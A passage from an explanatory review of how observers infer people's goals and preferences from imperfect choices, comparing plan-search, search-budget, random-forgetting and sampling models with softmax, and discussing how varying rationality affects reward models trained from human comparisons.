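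The chooser then follows the plan exactly until it ends or something unexpected happens, so one short search can cause a run of bad steps. In one example, a chooser who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door towards it, without noticing that reaching the gem also requires two other keys.

The observer infers the person's goal from their steps using a particle filter, a collection of weighted guesses that each consist of a goal and a plan for reaching it. After each observed step, the observer gives more weight to the guesses whose plans match it. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the observer drops the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it. The observer also assumes that its view of the person may be slightly wrong, so a guess whose plan doesn't match a step loses weight but isn't necessarily ruled out.

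In the corridor example, the observer might start with ten guesses in which the person wants the kitchen and ten in which they want the printer. On average, eight of the kitchen plans and two of the printer plans go left, which gives the correct odds of four to one for the kitchen. But the numbers vary, and 11% of the time (0.8^10) no printer plan goes left. The observer would then be almost certain that the person wants the kitchen, although the correct odds are still only four to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include a way to bring back abandoned goals and replan from the point where a guess went wrong, but they found that ten guesses per goal worked well without it when the observer knew the correct settings.

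### Results against a softmax observer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for comparison. In this method, the observer works out the value of every action for every goal and assumes that the person chooses actions by softmax at each step. The ordinary version spreads its computation over randomly selected states of the world. The informed version is given the states the person will pass through and concentrates its computation on them, but this information would not be available in live use.

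The four kinds of problem were a taxi carrying a passenger across a grid, a player collecting keys to reach one of three gems, someone stacking lettered blocks into one of five words, and an intruder attacking computer servers in one of 20 ways. The ordinary softmax observer did no better than guessing on the gem and intruder problems, even three-quarters of the way through, because it had not finished computing the values. This doesn't show that softmax describes people badly, and the informed version is a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of problems in which each observer ranked the true goal first.

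| Problem | Plan search, a quarter of the way | Informed softmax, a quarter of the way | Plan search, three-quarters | Informed softmax, three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Gems | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Lettered blocks | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Intruder | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

Plan search did better early on in three of the four problems, but informed softmax did better later in all four. The case for plan search therefore rests on its speed and its early guesses, which matter if a machine is meant to help before the person has finished.

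Plan search also gave the true goal a higher probability. Three-quarters of the way through the block problems, it gave the true word a probability of 90%, against 45% for informed softmax. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the model of the chooser, since a few steps can be strong evidence for a plan if all the randomness is in the planning. Another likely reason is the softmax observer's inverse temperature, β, which they set to 1, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 10% per step. Ten steps from the goal, a step towards it is then worth 0.9^9 = 0.39 and a step away 0.9^11 = 0.31. If those are the only two options, softmax with β = 1 predicts a step towards the goal only 52% of the time, so the steps people take provide little evidence about their goal. With β = 50, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for some simulated softmax choosers, it predicts a step towards the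 goal 98% of the time.

The test data also favour plan search, because the same planning model, with the same settings, generated the simulated choosers who made mistakes. Other tests changed the settings or the chooser. When the choosers used a better estimate of distance than the observer assumed, accuracy on the gems rose from 73% to 90%. When they used a cruder estimate of progress on the blocks, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The mismatch may not explain that fall, because a chooser with a crude estimate behaves more erratically, which makes its goal harder to infer even for an observer with the right model.

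Five people also took part, each producing 30 sequences of moves. Three-quarters of the way through a sequence, plan search ranked the person's true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the blocks. This is the most relevant result in the paper, because the moves came from people, not from agents built to fit the theory. But the main results include no figure for softmax on the same moves, so they don't show whether modelling the search helped.

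In a separate pilot, eight people watched ten of the gem sequences and guessed the goal. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those from plan search and at 0.51 with those from informed softmax. In one sequence, the player collects a key, walks on, and then turns back for another key that is useful only for reaching the blue gem. People and plan search both switched their guesses to the blue gem. Informed softmax still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because it assumes that the player makes fresh errors at every step and so could easily have turned back by accident.

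### A new budget for every move

Jacob and colleagues also make the search budget random, but their chooser draws a new one for every action, and the final action is still random. The observer adds up over the budgets it can't see:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | budget)

Suppose someone searches briefly 30% of the time and thoroughly 70% of the time. If they make a certain move with probability 0.2 after a brief search and 0.9 after a thorough one, the overall probability of that move is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. The observer estimates how often each person or group uses each search budget and, if the rewards are unknown, estimates them at the same time.

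The formula treats each action separately, so a short search on one move doesn't make a short search on the next more likely, beyond what the person's habits imply. Errors can still repeat, because someone who usually looks two steps ahead will tend to misjudge the same dead end each time. But the model has no plan that carries over from one step to the next, so an observer using it would count ten steps down a corridor as ten separate pieces of evidence.

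They applied the model to mazes, a language game and chess. The table compares the accuracy of the budget model with that of a model in which a different parameter varies between groups. The groups are based on the players' skill, the difficulty of the task or, in chess, the time allowed. The other parameter is the inverse temperature, except in chess, where it sets how widely a player explores before settling on a move.

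| Task | Groups | Varying the other parameter | Varying the search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (simulated) | Each agent | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game | Skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game | Difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess | Player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess | Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess | Time allowed | 43.61% | 44.15% |

In the mazes, each of five simulated agents prefers some exits to others and looks 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It estimates the value of the best place it can reach within that distance and makes a softmax choice over those estimates. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they generated the data with this same model, to check that the method works when its assumptions are true. The gap between 44% and 20% is still hard to interpret, because the softmax model did worse than picking one of the four directions at random, which would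 be right 25% of the time.

The budget model inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each agent looked. Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came from its estimates of the rewards. An observer trying to learn what someone wants could therefore know exactly how far that person looks ahead and still be wrong about which exit they prefer. Some errors were unavoidable, because even the true model can't predict the outcome of a random softmax choice.

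The colour game used 46,994 rounds between real people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one, and a listener has to pick it out. The budget in this game is the number of times the players reason about each other. Suppose the target is a bluish purple and another colour is a purer purple. A listener who takes words literally might pick the target 40% of the time on hearing "purple" and 90% on hearing "blue". A speaker who thinks about this listener, and chooses between the two words in proportion to their chance of success, says "blue" 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 69% of the time. A listener who thinks about that speaker will take "purple" as evidence for the other colour.

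Jacob and colleagues' models all made about equally good predictions, and a purely literal listener was already right 83.3% of the time. The estimated budgets were more informative. They suggested that the weakest pairs of players took words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. When the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty, they found reasoning about the other player only in the hardest ones. The estimated inverse temperatures showed no pattern as easy to interpret.

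In chess, the model player uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and spends more effort on moves that look good or that people often play. The budget is the number of positions in the tree. The estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if they measure thinking. But estimating the budgets improved accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. Most of the gain over a model that only imitates human moves (42.06%) came from searching at all, since a fixed budget of 100 positions already reached 43.64%.

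The baseline in chess was not softmax over the true values of the moves, so this result does not show whether a sampling or searching model of the chooser outperforms a softmax model. The observer also did not have to infer a goal, because all the players want to win. The chess results are better evidence that thinking time can be inferred from behaviour than that preferences can.

### A chooser who forgets at random

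In other models, the chooser plans well but works from faulty memories. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) describes someone who has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the end of a corridor that has the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. The person infers what is probably true from the remaining memories and then makes a softmax choice.

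If θ is 0.4, the memory of a single sighting lasts three steps with probability 0.6³ = 22%. Someone with three equally old sightings still remembers at least one of them 52% of the time. The simulated choosers learned to compensate for forgetting by looking again. With moderate forgetting they looked at the object several times before leaving, and with severe forgetting they went back to check. A chooser who kept no memories at all guessed without looking.

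Random memory loss is closer to sampling than a random search budget is, because the evidence behind a decision varies by chance from one occasion to the next. A lost memory stays lost until the person looks again, so the resulting mistakes can last for several steps. But the person uses every memory that survives rather than drawing a fixed number of samples.

The observer tries to infer θ, the person's rate of forgetting. For each candidate value, it keeps a set of possible memories, works out what the person would believe with each one, and gives more weight to the memories that make the observed action likely. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was about 0.009. In one run, 0.4 and 0.6 both remained plausible for a while, because people who forget at those rates can act alike.

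The small final error is partly due to the design. Zhu and colleagues used only simulated people, drew each one's θ from eleven evenly spaced values and gave the observer the same eleven to consider. The observer also knew the layout of the task, the person's goal and exactly how memories fade. It therefore only had to infer the person's limitation, which is easier than inferring the limitation and the goal together.

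They also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left simulated people alone if they had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful which way to turn, since they would immediately forget a reminder. An assistant that attributed every wrong turn to softmax noise would have no reason to choose a reminder over a direction. An experiment would be needed to find out whether reminders help real people as much.

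### When the observer does the sampling

The systems so far work from a short list of possible goals or settings. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people guess a goal when there are hundreds of possibilities. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks to spell a word and typed in guesses of what it was. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which gave between 145 and 807 possibilities depending on the puzzle.

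In this model, only the person watching samples. The person stacking the blocks searches deterministically with a fixed budget of 100 steps, then makes a softmax choice with β = 1. On seeing "ink", the watcher thinks of words that would complete it, such as "pink", and drops any word for which the stacker's moves don't make sense. If the stacker puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely.

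Words that come to mind easily would get too much weight if the observer didn't correct for it. Each new guess therefore gets a weight of

P(word) × P(moves | word) / P(word comes to mind)

Suppose "pink" and "drink" are equally common, with a probability of 2% each, but "pink" comes to mind 30% of the time and "drink" 5%. Before the observer considers the moves, each guess of "pink" gets a weight of 0.02/0.3 = 0.07 and each guess of "drink" gets 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. With many guesses, these weights correct for how much more often "pink" comes to mind. With only two, there is a 9% chance that both are "pink", and the observer is then certain the word is "pink" whatever the weights. Utility-weighted sampling has the same problem when there are few samples.

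The researchers measured how far the model's guesses overlapped with those of 100 participants, on a scale where 1 means identical. The sampling observer scored 0.35 with two guesses at a time. An observer who considered every word scored 0.31, and one who completed words without thinking about the moves scored at most 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. The sampling observer with two guesses also came closest to matching how much people's answers varied.

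This is some evidence that people infer goals from a few samples, but it doesn't show how many, because the sampling observer scored about 0.34 with 5, 10, 20 or 50 guesses. People also held on to misleading early guesses for longer than the model did when it used many samples, much as they do with hypotheses about a block's colour.

In a further result that bears on the 2020 system, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared two kinds of search for the imagined stacker, A* and a simpler one that looks at nearby positions first. The simpler search matched people's guesses slightly better, and they suggest that people may not imagine the details of how others search. This doesn't show how people plan their own moves, but it weakens the case that an observer with a detailed model of search reasons as people do.

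### Learning rewards from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare two answers to the same question. Developers fit a reward model that scores each answer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption that people choose between the answers by applying a softmax to the two scores, with a fixed inverse temperature. Under this assumption, only the final choice is random, and everyone is equally reliable on every question.

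This assumption could mislead a reward model if people sample. Suppose two ten-paragraph answers are equally good, except that one contains a dangerous mistake in a single paragraph. People who read three of its paragraphs at random miss the mistake 70% of the time and then choose between the answers at random. They therefore choose the safe answer 30% + 35% = 65% of the time, which with β = 1 implies a score difference of 0.62. Now suppose that 80% of people reject an answer for its irritating tone, which is obvious in every paragraph. This implies a difference of 1.39. The reward model would penalize the dangerous mistake less than half as much as the tone, even though everyone who noticed the mistake rejected the answer.

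Horter and colleagues keep the softmax formula but let β vary from one comparison to the next. They ask a language model how likely it is that the preferred answer reflects a known bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that includes it. If that probability is D, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is now a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

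For example, suppose three people prefer a biased answer and one prefers the correct one. With β fixed at 1, the best fit puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1. If the judge gives D = 0.8 to the three and D = 0.2 to the other, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6, because the observer treats the majority's choices as nearly random.

They report that this makes the trained models less likely to prefer biased answers, even when most of the training comparisons are biased, and doesn't harm performance on unrelated tasks. But they created the biased comparisons artificially, by taking test questions with known answers and marking the biased answer as preferred. By default, three comparisons favored the biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer. The method also depends on the judge, whose scores tended to point the wrong way for some biases. They had to reverse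 those scores after checking 20 examples of each bias.

A low β also can't represent a bias towards the worse answer, because softmax still gives the better answer a higher probability. If a bias makes most people prefer the worse answer, a low β only makes the observer learn less from them. An observer with the right model of the bias could learn more, because it would know which way to correct.

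Horter and colleagues cite earlier work in which β depends on the type of feedback, on the person's expertise, or on signs of difficulty such as clicks and time spent. The last of these treats the time a person takes as a clue to how noisy their choice is. In the drift-diffusion model, the time is also direct evidence about how far apart the options are. The formulas for that model's choices and average times imply that

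v / a = (2P − 1) / T

where v is the rate at which evidence builds up, a is the threshold, P is the share of choices for the first option and T is the average time.

Response times help most when people agree. Suppose all ten people in a group prefer answer A to B, taking one second on average, and all ten prefer C to D, taking two. Softmax can't be used to estimate the size of either difference, since a larger gap always fits unanimous choices better. By the formula, the gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D, if the threshold is the same. But if people spend half a second of each response time reading and pressing a button, it is three times as large. With long answers, reading probably takes most of the time, so an observer would have to separate reading time from decision time before trusting such an estimate.

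### Cost, realism and extra parameters

Despite the objection that these models take too much computation, plan search needed only three seconds before it could interpret the first move on the gems, while the ordinary softmax observer needed about 55 minutes of preparation. Most of this difference comes from how each observer worked out the routes. The 2024 model combines softmax actions with a limited search, and its computation grows only in proportion to the product of the number of goals, the search budget and the number of moves. For 800 words, ten moves and a budget of 100, that is about 800,000 search steps, which is manageable. An observer can therefore use a fast planner and still assume softmax, so a fair comparison of models of the chooser would give them all the same planner.

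The amount of computation is a more serious problem when the modelled chooser has to adapt to their own limits. Zhu and colleagues had to train a separate simulated chooser for each rate of forgetting before the observer could start. If the goal were also unknown, they would have to train one for each combination of goal and forgetting rate.

Another objection is that people may not think as the model describes. An observer who wrongly assumes that people follow one plan to the end will treat ten careful, separate decisions as one and learn too little from them. In robustness tests, plan search inferred goals fairly well from choosers with other settings and from five people. This gives some reassurance, but the tests don't show that plan search made smaller errors than other observers with equally wrong models.

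The models also have extra parameters, and a more flexible model can fit better without being a better account of how people decide. Evans and colleagues add beliefs, impatience and foresight to utilities and noise, and their observer can often explain the same walk in several ways. The comparisons by Jacob and colleagues are more informative because the rival models of the colour game and chess could also vary from group to group. On this human data, the search-budget model scored between 0.8 percentage points worse and 0.5 points better than its rivals. Its large gain was in the mazes, where the budget model itself had generated the data.

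The estimated budgets rise with skill and thinking time in chess, which neither the fitting procedure nor extra flexibility alone would guarantee. A comparable test for goal inference would be to give people known goals, record their moves, and compare a searching or sampling chooser with a softmax chooser that has the same planner, the same number of adjustable parameters, and an inverse temperature fitted to other people's moves. The 150 human sequences from 2020 would be enough for a small version of this test.
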